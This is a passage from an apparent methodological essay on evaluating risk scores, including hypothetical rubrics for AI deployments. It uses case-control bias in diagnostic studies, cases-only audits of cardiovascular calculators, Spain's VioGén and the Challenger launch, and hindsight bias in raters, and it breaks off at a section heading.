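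Even in the last row, a flagged deployment has three times the average risk. A threefold error would exaggerate the worth of a decent rubric, but it could not make a useless one look like Rubric A. Rubric B, which flags 80% of both cases and non-cases, would appear to flag 80% of cases and 57% of controls, which would impress few people. But an inflation of 37, the upper end of the 2006 interval, would be enough to give a useless rubric an odds ratio of 36.

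Errors in sensitivity and specificity can also cancel out in the odds ratio, a limitation that Rutjes and colleagues acknowledge. A test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an odds ratio of 36, as does one with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, but at a base rate of 1% the first has a positive predictive value of 7.5% and the second 4.3%. The figure of 1.1 for ordinary case-control designs therefore doesn't prove that their sensitivity and specificity were right.

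### Where the controls come from

Severe cases tend to raise sensitivity, and very healthy controls raise specificity because few of them have the conditions that cause false positives. Hall, Kea and Wang (2019), in *Recognising Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests Part 1*, illustrate both effects with an imagined study of whether pain on tapping the lower right abdomen helps diagnose children with suspected appendicitis. The cases come from surgical records. The controls are children of the same age and sex who came to the emergency department with stomach pain and went home without a diagnosis of appendicitis. The investigators find a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

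Every control in this example had stomach pain, but doctors had been confident enough to send these children home, and they would have been less confident about a child with marked tenderness. The controls would therefore include too few children with this sign, and specificity would come out too high. Hall and colleagues suggest including children whom doctors admitted with other diagnoses, and children who had surgery that found no appendicitis. Using only the children who had surgery would make specificity come out too low, since surgeons chose them because they looked like cases and many would have had the tenderness.

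The effect can be large for a rubric too. Rubric A flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless deployments. Suppose 2,000 of these are consumer products with wide reach, much like the systems that cause incidents, and 7,900 are minor internal tools. The rubric might flag 900 of the products and 90 of the tools. An investigator then compares the 100 cases with controls from one of three sources:

| Source of controls | Apparent specificity | Diagnostic odds ratio | Predictive value calculated for all deployments |
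|---|---|---|---|
| Internal tools | 99% | 347 | 41% |
| Random sample of all non-cases | 90% | 36 | 7.5% |
| Consumer products | 55% | 4.9 | 1.8% |

All three would be case-control validations of the same rubric on the same cases, so the label "case-control" would barely help a reader tell which row is which.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, draw a more useful distinction, based on how many "gates", or sets of entry criteria, a study has. According to the definitions quoted in *Use of test accuracy study design labels in NICE's diagnostic guidance*, all patients in a single-gate study meet the same criteria, typically based on symptoms, while a two-gate study has one set of criteria for people with the disease and another for people without it. The appendicitis study used two gates, because its cases came from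 the operating theatre and its controls from the discharge list.

The leg-clot study by Biesheuvel and colleagues shows why the source of cases and controls matters more than sampling by outcome. Its cases and controls were all patients suspected of having a clot, and the samples did not inflate estimates of the test's accuracy. This finding is more convincing than a comparison of separate publications because the patients, the test and the reference scan were all the same. It is also consistent with the figure of 1.1 for case-control studies that avoided pairing severe cases with healthy controls, though the confidence interval for that figure is too wide to make it reliable.

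*Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis*, a meta-analysis of a blood marker for sepsis, provides somewhat better evidence on the choice of controls. Doctors need such a marker to distinguish sepsis from severe inflammation without infection. In four studies whose controls all had that kind of inflammation, the pooled AUC was 0.85 (interval 0.82 to 0.88). In six studies that also had healthy people among the controls, it was 0.90 (0.88 to 0.92). The meta-analysis describes these AUCs as similar and gives no significance test. But the intervals overlap only at 0.88, and the marker ranks 15% of case-control pairs wrongly in the first set of studies, compared with 10% in the second. Some of this difference may have causes other than the choice of controls, since the two AUCs come from different studies.

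Rutjes and colleagues note that the spectrum effects of using healthy controls may be an advantage early in the investigation of a new test, but that a study of its overall clinical performance should closely mimic one in which all participants enter as a single group. A marker that can't separate the gravely ill from the healthy isn't worth a larger study. An investigator could screen rubrics the same way, discarding any that fail to separate notorious disasters from hobby projects, as long as nobody reports the accuracy from that comparison as the accuracy in use.

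*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes case-control studies as the typical first validation of deep-learning algorithms that read scans, because they are convenient and make it easier to establish who has the disease. It warns that dividing people cleanly into diseased and healthy may inflate measured performance, because it leaves out patients with conditions that imitate the disease and patients with several illnesses at once.

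### Selection without separate controls

A study with a single gate can still have a selected sample, because investigators can leave out patients who are hard to test or whose results are hard to read. These are often the patients on whom the test fails. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of ultrasound for clots in the leg veins. One team enrolled patients consecutively and found that emergency doctors' scans had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies with non-consecutive samples reported a sensitivity of 100% and specificities from 92% to 100%. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the operators may also have differed in skill.

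Unclear results raise the same problem after enrolment. Scans of the coronary arteries can be unreadable where calcium has built up. Researchers who pooled studies of these scans compared several ways of handling the unreadable ones. Counting each as an error (a false negative if the patient had the disease, a false positive otherwise) gave an AUC of 0.93. The other approaches, which included dropping the unreadable segments or the patients who had them, gave 0.96 to 0.99. In a test of an AI rubric, the equivalent exclusion would be to drop every deployment whose documentation was too thin to rate. If thin documentation goes with poor oversight, those deployments may include a disproportionate share of the incidents.

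Selection can also make a test look worse. Rutjes and colleagues found that the odds ratio was half as high when investigators selected patients who had been referred for the test as when they selected patients by symptoms (interval 0.3 to 0.9). They suggest that patients who almost certainly have the disease may go straight to further care without the test, while those who almost certainly don't have it are never referred. This removes both the easy cases and the easy non-cases. The result is at least as solid as the one for healthy controls, since its interval excludes 1 and the effect hardly varied between meta-analyses.

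### Tests for spinal tuberculosis

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, found no sign that control groups had inflated the measured accuracy of Xpert, an automated test that detects the DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium in tissue or pus. Across nine studies that judged Xpert against a combination of laboratory and clinical evidence, its pooled sensitivity was 77%, its specificity rounded to 100%, and its diagnostic odds ratio was 213. When the researchers excluded four studies that they considered to have overt control groups, sensitivity in the remaining five was 80%, specificity was 99% and the odds ratio was 280.

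This is weak evidence against a universal threefold inflation. With five studies left, the interval for the odds ratio ran from 69 to 1,130. A third of 213 is 71, which falls inside that range, so the analysis can't rule out an error of the size that Lijmer and colleagues found. The classification of studies by design is also uncertain, because Ye and colleagues list two of the four dropped studies as having enrolled patients with suspected spinal tuberculosis, which sounds more like a one-gate design than a two-gate one.

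Another reason to expect little change for this test is that people without tuberculosis seldom have the bacterium's DNA in their spinal tissue, whether they are healthy or have another spinal disease. Specificity was at least 96% in all nine studies, so using healthy controls could barely raise it. AI rubrics differ because a harmless deployment can have millions of users and act without approval, and a rubric that scores those traits will flag it.

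The choice of reference standard made a much larger difference. In six studies that counted only patients with a positive bacterial culture as cases, sensitivity was 94%, specificity was 62% and the odds ratio was 26. Cultures often miss spinal tuberculosis because the lesions contain few bacteria. When Xpert correctly detected an infection that the culture had missed, these studies counted the result as a false positive. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of studies only partly overlap, but an eightfold change in the odds ratio suggests that investigators should worry about the definition of a case at least as much as about recruitment. A test of an AI rubric would have the same problem if its list of incidents omitted unreported harms, because correct flags on the systems involved would look like false alarms.

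### From diagnostic tests to prognostic scores

All the comparisons above concern tests for a condition that is already present. The reasoning about controls applies to prognosis with little change. Easy controls, such as hobby projects, raise a rubric's specificity whether or not the harm in the cases had begun when assessors rated them.

The reasoning about cases applies less widely. Severe incidents raise a rubric's apparent sensitivity only if the rubric detects them more often than mild ones, as in the severity-mix formula earlier. A prognostic study can resemble a diagnostic one if investigators measure the predictors so near the outcome that the harm is already under way.

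Some direct evidence on prediction models comes from *Large-scale validation of the Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool (PROBAST)* (Venema, Wessler and colleagues, 2021), which used a short form of that checklist and reports that models at high risk of bias show poorer discrimination, meaning that they are worse at ranking people who have the outcome above people who don't. This supports taking design faults seriously outside diagnosis. It is weaker evidence about case-control recruitment in particular, because a PROBAST rating combines faults in the choice of participants with faults in the statistical analysis and elsewhere, so a model can be rated high risk even if its cases were not chosen by outcome.

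Case-control sampling from the Rotterdam breast cancer cohort did not inflate BOADICEA's concordance index, which agrees with the leg-clot study. For prognosis too, choosing people by outcome therefore does not make a score look better if the cases and controls come from the same source.

Of the findings from diagnostic studies, the size of the error transfers least well to prognostic scores. The tests that Rutjes and colleagues analysed had a median diagnostic odds ratio of 30, and prognostic scores are often far weaker. The median polygenic score described earlier caught 11% of future patients with a false-positive rate of 5%, an odds ratio of about 2.3. If a case-control study tripled that odds ratio, the score would seem to catch 27% at the same false-positive rate. The same multiplier would raise Rubric A's sensitivity from 57% to 80%. The diagnostic studies give no reason to expect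 one multiplier to apply to such different scores, and they found large variation even among diagnostic tests.

Dividing a rubric's odds ratio by three is therefore not a sound correction. An auditor can estimate the error better by scoring two groups of controls against the same cases, one consisting of the harmless systems that were easiest to find and the other drawn at random from the deployments that could have produced the cases. The difference in specificity between the two groups would show how much the convenient controls had exaggerated the rubric's performance.

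## Audits of people and flights where the harm had already happened

All the case-control studies above had a comparison group, even if it was a poor one. Some widely reported tests of risk scores are cases-only audits, which have no comparison group.

### Heart attack patients in New York

In November 2025, Anna Mueller, Amir Ahmadi and colleagues published an audit of two calculators that American doctors use to decide who should take a statin to lower their cholesterol. Both estimate the ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (ASCVD), which mainly means heart attacks and strokes caused by plaque in the arteries. The older one, the ASCVD Risk Estimator Plus, uses equations from 2013. The newer one, PREVENT, which the American Heart Association introduced in 2023, leaves out race and includes kidney function.

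The audit covered 465 people aged 65 or younger, with no known coronary artery disease, whom two New York hospitals had treated for a first heart attack since 2020. (The press release, Mount Sinai's *Current Heart Attack Screening Tools Are Not Optimal*, gives 474 in its text and 465 in its figure.) The researchers calculated the score each patient would have had two days before the heart attack. Patients qualified for a statin if their risk was at least 7.5%, or if they had diabetes or very high LDL cholesterol. HealthDay's *Cardiac Screening Tools Fail to Identify Many Patients at Risk* (2025) gives the full breakdown:

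| Group two days before the heart attack | Older calculator | PREVENT |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, under 5% | 33% | 45% |
| Borderline risk, 5 to 7.5% | 12% | 16% |
| Intermediate risk, 7.5 to 20% | 34% | 23% |
| High risk, over 20% | 10% | 3% |
| Qualified through LDL or diabetes despite a lower score | 10% | 13% |

The older calculator therefore left 209 patients (45%) without a recommendation for treatment, and PREVENT left 285 (61%). Symptoms gave most patients little warning either, since 279 (60%) first had chest pain or breathlessness less than two days before they came to hospital.

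Ahmadi concluded that such tools "often fail to reflect the true risk for many individual patients". He and his colleagues want doctors to look for plaque with scans instead of relying mainly on scores and symptoms to decide who gets preventive care. They argue that doctors usually reassure a patient who has a low score and no symptoms, although that patient may already have silent plaque. By the time symptoms appear, it is often too late to prevent the heart attack, but a scan could find the disease while there is still time to treat it.

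*Limitations of Risk and Symptom-Based Screening* (Chazal, 2026), a letter about the study, supports the move towards imaging but points out its limits. Calcium scans are cheap but miss plaque that has not calcified, which is common in younger patients. CT angiography finds more of it but costs more. The TRANSFORM randomised trial and the DECIDE registry are still testing whether this approach helps. In an interview about an earlier version of the audit, one of the study's researchers told the medical news outlet AJMC (2024) that screening whole populations would first need a randomised trial and evidence of cost-effectiveness. HealthDay notes that the study's disclosures included financial ties to HeartFlow and Elucid BioImaging, which analyse heart scans.

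The audit does show that guidelines based on these calculators would not have offered a statin to about half of these patients. If anything, scoring patients as they were two days before the heart attack favoured the calculators, because a statin takes years to work and most of the patients would have had lower scores when they were younger.

As with Rubrics A and B, we can't tell whether the calculators ranked people badly without the flag rate, which the audit doesn't give. PREVENT would have qualified 39% of the patients for a statin, counting those with diabetes or high LDL. If 10% of all New Yorkers of similar age would have qualified, that group had heart attacks at nearly six times the rate of everyone else. If 39% would have qualified, the two rates were equal and the calculator didn't identify people at higher risk.

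Some indirect evidence suggests that the share was small. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026), only 8 million Americans aged 30 to 59 have a ten-year risk of at least 3% on PREVENT. But that figure excludes people in their early sixties, whose risks are higher, and those who qualify through diabetes or LDL alone.

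### PREVENT against the older calculator

The older calculator missed 45% of these 465 patients and PREVENT missed 61%. This doesn't show that the older calculator is better, because any score can miss fewer patients by assigning everyone a higher risk. Doubling every PREVENT risk would move many of these patients above 7.5% without making PREVENT better at telling high-risk people from low-risk people.

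*Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Saldivar Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) reports that PREVENT's risk estimates are generally 40% to 50% lower than the older calculator's. Khan and colleagues calculated that a 4% threshold on PREVENT would make almost as many adults eligible for statins as a 7.5% threshold on the older calculator, according to ConsultantLive's *11 Million American Adults Eligible for Statin Therapy for ASCVD*. When the two are compared at 7.5%, PREVENT therefore flags fewer people.

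The 2026 American cholesterol guideline adopted PREVENT and lowered the threshold for intermediate risk, the level at which it recommends a statin, to a ten-year risk of 5%. The 16% of Mount Sinai patients whose PREVENT risk was between 5% and 7.5% would now be above the threshold. The share of patients PREVENT missed would fall from 61% to 45%, the same as the older calculator's share, although no patient's score has changed.

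The new guideline also lets doctors consider statins for people at lower ten-year risk, including adults aged 30 to 59 whose thirty-year risk is high. As a result, 41% of untreated American adults without ASCVD can now be considered for statins, up from 26%, according to the American College of Cardiology. A repeat of the Mount Sinai audit under these rules would find fewer missed patients, but much of the improvement would come from flagging more people.

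A cohort shows both sides of this trade. Scheuermann, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of the American Heart Association PREVENT Cardiovascular Disease Risk Equations*, applied both calculators to participants in a national health survey and used death records to find out who died of cardiovascular disease within ten years. They cross-classified 729 people who did and 19,667 who did not. Their counts give the following results:

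| Calculator and threshold | Deaths flagged, of 729 | Others flagged, of 19,667 | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older calculator, 7.5% | 683 (94%) | 7,113 (36%) | 8.8% |
| PREVENT, 7.5% | 658 (90%) | 5,294 (27%) | 11.1% |
| PREVENT, 5% | 686 (94%) | 6,777 (34%) | 9.2% |

At a 7.5% threshold, the older calculator flagged 25 more of the people who died of cardiovascular disease than PREVENT did, so it would have looked better in a cases-only audit here too. It also flagged 1,819 more people who did not die of cardiovascular disease, or 73 for each extra death flagged. With its threshold lowered to 5%, PREVENT flagged three more of the deaths than the older calculator did at 7.5%, and 336 fewer of the other people. A difference of three deaths could easily be chance, but the older calculator's apparent lead disappears when the two flag similar numbers of people.

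Both calculators flagged at least 90% of the people in this survey who died, a much higher share than they flagged among the Mount Sinai heart attack patients. Age probably explains much of the difference. Both scores rise steeply with age, and the survey included many older people, while the Mount Sinai researchers left out everyone over 65. The outcomes also differ, since the survey counted only deaths, including those from kinds of heart disease that plaque does not cause.

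PREVENT also outperformed the older equations in a cohort closer in age to the Mount Sinai patients. Downie, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health*, studied 1,998 Black and White adults from Baltimore who were 30 to 64 years old when they joined the HANDLS study. Over ten years, 55 died of cardiovascular disease. The AUC was 0.77 for PREVENT (95% interval 0.71 to 0.83) and 0.71 for the older equations (0.64 to 0.78), a statistically significant difference.

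Most of PREVENT's advantage in HANDLS came from people who did not die of cardiovascular disease. Downie and colleagues recalibrated both scores, then checked whether each person's risk was higher or lower on PREVENT than on the other score. Among those who did not die of cardiovascular disease, the share with a lower risk exceeded the share with a higher risk by 29 percentage points. Among the 55 who did, the share with a higher risk exceeded the share with a lower one by only 9 points, with an interval from −18 to 38. An auditor who looked only at the deaths would have seen no clear difference between the scores.

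### Which calculator has the right numbers

The HANDLS data can't show whether either calculator's risks are the right size, because both also predict non-fatal events, which Downie and colleagues could not count. Saldivar Murphy and colleagues had data on both kinds of event for 6,098 people aged 45 to 84 in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), of whom 366 had a heart attack, a stroke or a fatal coronary event. The older calculator predicted between 1.6 and 2 times as many events as occurred in each of its four risk groups. For PREVENT, the ratio of observed to predicted events was between 0.81 and 1.15. The two calculators ranked people about equally well, with concordance indices of 0.730 and 0.727.

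The older calculator may therefore have done better at Mount Sinai partly because it overstates risk. MESA is a favourable setting for PREVENT, because PREVENT's developers used MESA data, but the older calculator also overestimated risk in other cohorts. Among 298,276 patients in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, it overestimated risk substantially, while PREVENT was close to calibrated. In the Chinese cohort of 79,497 people in *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, the older calculator overestimated risk by 35% in men and 15% in women.

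*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure*, however, found that the older calculator overestimated risk overall in a large American cohort. Among people not taking statins, its estimates were close to the observed risk, while PREVENT's were too low. This matters to doctors deciding whether to start a patient on a statin, because they want to know the patient's risk without one. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* cites recent studies in which PREVENT underestimated risk for Black patients, veterans, socioeconomically disadvantaged groups, and people on Medicaid or without insurance.

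The largest error was in patients with rheumatoid arthritis. In *Performance of the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Calculator*, these patients had 2.25 times as many events as PREVENT predicted, and 1.38 times as many as the older calculator predicted. PREVENT's sensitivity was also lower, at 62% against 76%. An audit of only the patients who had events would again have favoured the older calculator, which was in fact better calibrated for this group. But the auditor could not have known from PREVENT's lower sensitivity alone whether its predicted risks were too low, as in rheumatoid arthritis, or the older calculator's were too high, as in MESA.

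### A cohort table from Bogotá

Rodríguez-Ariza, Cabrera-Villamizar and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of the ACC/AHA ASCVD risk score*, applied the older calculator to 918 patients at a Colombian hospital and found 40 heart attacks and strokes over the next ten years. The last column below shows the number of events expected from the limits of each risk group. For example, 83 people with risks above 20% should have at least 17 events between them.

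| Calculated risk | Patients | Observed events | Published expected events | Events implied by the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 540 | 7 (1.3%) | 7.5 | Up to 27 |
| 5 to 7.5% | 116 | 2 (1.7%) | 2.5 | 6 to 9 |
| 7.5 to 20% | 179 | 23 (12.8%) | 23.4 | 13 to 36 |
| Over 20% | 83 | 8 (9.6%) | 8.4 | 17 or more |

Nine of the 40 events (22.5%) happened to people below the 7.5% threshold. An auditor who had only those 40 patients could report that the calculator missed more than a fifth of them, or 32 of the 40 with a threshold of 20%. The full table shows that 11.8% of the people above the 7.5% threshold had an event, more than eight times the 1.4% rate among those below it.

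Rodríguez-Ariza and colleagues concluded that the calculator was well calibrated because the published expected events agree closely with the observed ones. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the expected numbers seem to come from a regression that the researchers fitted to the same patients, using the calculator's variables. This would explain why the expected rate was 10.1% in a group whose calculated risks all exceeded 20%. The calculator's own predictions overstated risk in that top group at least twofold, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 2% of the time. Treatment during the ten years may have prevented some events in that group.

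The 40 cases alone suggest that the calculator underestimates danger, but its clearest fault in the cohort was that it overestimated danger for the people it rated highest.

### The prevention paradox and missed cases

In *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations* (1985), the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described the same pattern as the earlier calibrated score example, in which a large group at low risk produced more cases than a small group at higher risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. Each mother under 30 has a very low risk, but there are so many of them that they had about half of the affected babies, while mothers aged 40 or over had 13%.

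Rose called one consequence of this the "prevention paradox". A measure that greatly benefits a population may offer little to each person who takes part. If everyone ate slightly less salt, many strokes might be avoided, but almost nobody who changed their diet would have had one of those strokes. Writers on risk scores now often use the name for the pattern of cases itself.

*Risk–Treatment Discordance and Fatal Cardiovascular Disease* (Potter, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) reports cardiovascular deaths among 39,277 participants in an American health survey. People with diagnosed cardiovascular disease died of it at a rate of 11.54 per 1,000 person-years, about twelve times the rate of 0.97 among people without a diagnosis. But undiagnosed people still accounted for 38.5% of cardiovascular deaths when the sample was weighted to represent the country, and for 963 of 1,606 deaths (60%) in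 the unweighted sample. These shares do not show that a diagnosis is useless for predicting the risk of dying from heart disease.

A missed case shows that someone below the threshold can come to harm, and that a policy of treating only people above it will leave that person untreated. Mueller and colleagues have good grounds for both claims. But a missed case doesn't show that the person's stated risk was wrong, because some people with a correctly stated low risk will still come to harm.

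A better argument for imaging than the number of misses is that a scan might distinguish people at very different risks within a group, even if the calculator is calibrated for that group. A heart attack is also some evidence that the patient had plaque the calculator could not measure. But a scan would find plaque in many people who never have a heart attack, so evaluating this argument requires data on them too.

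MESA researchers scanned people at the start of the study and then followed them. Saldivar Murphy and colleagues found that among MESA participants with a PREVENT risk under 3%, 7.0% of those with a coronary calcium score of at least 100 had an event within ten years, compared with 0.9% of those with no calcium. Among participants with a PREVENT risk of 3% to 5%, the figures were 8.4% and 2.4%. These results support scanning much more strongly than the Mount Sinai audit does, because they show that a scan distinguishes higher-risk from lower-risk people whom PREVENT had rated alike. Trials would still be needed to show that treating people based on their scans prevents heart attacks.

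Calcium scans would also look bad in a cases-only audit. The published rates imply that about 14 of the roughly 41 events in the group at 3% to 5% risk happened to people with no calcium, so an auditor could report that scans had missed a third of the events.

Saldivar Murphy and colleagues give one cases-only figure of their own: 88.9% of the people who had an event despite a PREVENT risk below 5% had at least one further risk factor, such as a family history of early disease or a raised marker of inflammation. These factors carry some information, but much less than a reader might infer from that figure. Among everyone with a PREVENT risk below 5% who had the inflammation test, 45% had a raised marker. The event rate was 2.8% in those people and 1.7% in the rest.

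A bigger audit would not solve the problem. Nurmohamed, Ngo-Metzger and colleagues (2025), in *First myocardial infarction*, examined the records of 4,657,412 Americans with a first heart attack. Half had no documented symptoms beforehand, and 18% had no documented risk factor. More than half of those who had seen a doctor and had a documented risk factor were not taking any cardiovascular drug. That is useful to know about their care, but without similar records for people who had no heart attack, nobody can calculate how much a risk factor raised the risk. The records also seem incomplete, since only 27% of these patients, whose median age was 70, had documented hypertension, compared with 44% of the younger people in MESA. Several of the researchers work for Cleerly, another company that analyses heart scans.

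### Women killed after a low police rating

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to rate the danger to women who report violence by a current or former partner. Officers answer a questionnaire, and an algorithm turns the answers into a risk grade, which helps determine how much protection the woman gets. Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré of the *New York Times* reported in *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her* (2024) that at least 247 women had been killed since 2007 after police had rated them with VioGén. A judicial review of 98 killings found that the system had graded 55 of the women (56%) as at negligible or low risk.

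Spain's interior ministry replied that killings are hard to predict because they are so rare, and that VioGén had helped reduce violence against women. It said the women killed were about 0.03% of the 814,000 victims of reported violence since 2007, and that repeat attacks had fallen from 40% of cases to about 15%. The fall is weak evidence that the algorithm helped, since much else about policing and the law could have changed over those years.

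We can't tell from the 56% or the 0.03% whether the grades separated women in more danger from women in less, because that depends on how many women received each grade. The *New York Times* reported that 83% of the 92,000 active cases had one of the two lowest grades. If the same share applied when the 98 women were rated, the other 17% of women accounted for 44% of the killings. They would have been killed at nearly four times the rate of women with the two lowest grades, roughly 8 per 10,000 compared with 2.

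This estimate is rough because the active cases and the 98 killings come from different periods. Police also give more protection to women with higher grades, which may have prevented some killings and made the grades look less informative than they were. Still, the estimate suggests that VioGén distinguished somewhat between levels of danger, even though more than half of the women killed were in the two lowest grades.

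Rates among all the women rated also support a criticism of the label "negligible" that the killings alone could not support. According to the ministry's figures, about 8% of women graded as being at negligible risk later reported further harm, as did 14% of those graded low. The two grades are in the right order, but a chance of about one in twelve is not negligible. The label could mislead an officer deciding how closely to watch a case, or a woman deciding whether to go home.

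In 2025 the ministry introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, which no longer has the negligible grade. This removes the misleading label, but it also means that a future audit will find no killings in the negligible group, whether or not the new system better identifies which women are in danger.

### The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, managers and engineers discussed whether the space shuttle *Challenger* could safely launch in unusually cold weather the next morning. They were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, which had suffered heat damage on some earlier flights. The shuttle launched, a joint leaked hot gas, and all seven crew members died.

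The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, reported in 1986 that managers had compared the temperatures only of flights with O-ring damage. The joint temperatures at launch for these seven flights were 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and warmest of the seven had the most instances of damage, so someone looking only at this list could reasonably think that temperature made little difference.

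The flights without damage change the picture completely. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, analysed the 23 earlier flights whose boosters had been recovered:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 16 |

The four coldest flights all had damage, compared with three of the other 19. (The commission counted 20 warmer flights, apparently including one whose boosters had sunk.) If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 250.

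A temperature threshold of 65°F flags only four of the 23 flights as cold, and all four had damage. An audit of just the seven damaged flights would still have rated cold weather a poor risk score, because the threshold misses three of them, giving a sensitivity of only 57%.

Dalal and colleagues also fitted a logistic model to the 23 flights. They estimated at least a 13% probability of a catastrophic joint failure for a launch at 31°F, the temperature at which *Challenger* took off, compared with about 2% at 60°F. These figures are uncertain because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any earlier launch, and the model extrapolates the trend that far. The difference in damage between the colder flights (four of four) and the warmer ones (three of 19) doesn't depend on extrapolation, and the records showing it existed the night before the launch.

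## Scoring after the outcome is known

PREVENT calculates risk from inputs such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol level, and the same inputs give the same score whether or not the patient later had a heart attack. An AI rubric usually calls for judgement, for example about how closely people supervised a system. If an auditor applies the rubric after an incident, the incident can influence the score in three ways. The auditor may know about it. The record may contain facts that people recorded or uncovered only because of it. The auditor may also have chosen the scoring date by counting back from it, as the Mount Sinai researchers did when they scored patients as of two days before their heart attacks.

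### Raters who know what happened

Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between British and Gurkha forces in 1814, and asked them to estimate the probability of each of four outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Each group was told a different outcome, so three of the four reports were false.

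Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. The estimated chance of a Gurkha victory was 21% among students who read no ending and 38% among those who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all of them, participants who read an outcome rated it more likely than those who read no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Because the four possible outcomes were incompatible, the same account couldn't justify greater confidence in each of them.

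Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won rated the relevance of one fact, that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, at an average of 5.8 on a seven-point scale. Students who weren't told the outcome rated it 4.3. Knowing the outcome could affect rubric scores in the same way, because a rater has to decide which facts about a system bear on each criterion.

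Asking people to ignore the outcome did little to reduce its effect. In a second experiment, 80 students read an ending and then answered as they would have if they had not known it. The reported outcome still gained 9.2 points, not significantly less than in the first experiment. In a third, 94 students estimated the answers of other students who had not known the ending, and the gain was 8.7 points.

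Later attempts to repeat the second experiment had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) replicated the effect with 890 participants, finding an average of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure, from 2024, also extended the experiment to depressive symptoms, and FORRT quotes its result in nearly the same words, so the two failures may be reports of one study.

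The difference between 0.60 and 0.12 matters a great deal when testing a rubric. Suppose a useless rubric gives cases and non-cases the same normal distribution of totals, with a cutoff that flags the top 20% of each group. If scorers' knowledge of the incidents raised the cases' totals by 0.60 standard deviations, the rubric would flag 40% of cases and have an AUC of 0.66. If it raised them by 0.12, the rubric would flag 24% of cases and have an AUC of 0.53.

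Testing a rubric requires the score a rater would have given without knowing the outcome. If the rater uses the incident to work out the score, the score's agreement with the incident is not evidence that the rubric works. This is true even though raising the score may be reasonable, since a system that failed was probably riskier than one that didn't. Fischhoff concedes that people may sometimes learn something real from an outcome.

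Knowing how severe the harm was can also affect judgments of care. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which anaesthesia had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the original and altered cases at random into two sets, and 112 anaesthetists who did not know the study's purpose judged whether the care had been appropriate. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

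Every patient in that study had come to harm, so the bias can affect an audit that includes only cases. In the earlier example, the rubric could catch 95% of severe incidents and 50% of mild ones simply because raters judged the same safeguards more harshly after severe harm. But Caplan and colleagues asked for personal judgements of reasonable practice, and a criterion such as the number of users at launch leaves a rater less room to be influenced by the outcome.

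A later study, *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, found a similar pattern among emergency physicians and general practitioners who judged four cases with good or bad endings. In three of the cases, a bad ending made doctors more likely to call the care inadequate and raised their estimates of how likely the bad outcome had been. The exception was a headache case with a rare bad outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988) found that participants rated a decision as better thought out when it had turned out well, even though those who were asked felt that outcomes should not count.

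Instructions may reduce hindsight bias in some settings. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022) had the same people judge a scenario several times, and their estimates fell when they were asked for a foresight judgement after a hindsight one. In the study closest to risk scoring, *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) asked 52 novices and 49 forensic professionals to rate an offender's risk of re-offending. The novices showed hindsight bias, and a warning about it reduced it. The professionals showed no significant bias, but with about 16 of them in each of three conditions, the study had less than an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.60 standard deviations.

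Blinding, which means hiding the outcome from the rater, has better support than warnings. In Fischhoff's first experiment, the students who read no ending were in effect blind raters. PSNet, a patient-safety site run by an American government agency, recommends hiding the outcome from reviewers and having an independent panel follow a structured assessment. But Fischhoff chose events that his students would not recognise, whereas a rater who reads a description of a notorious chatbot will probably recognise it even without its name. A cases-only audit also cannot be fully blinded once raters know its design, because they know that every system on the list failed.

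### Records that grow because of the outcome

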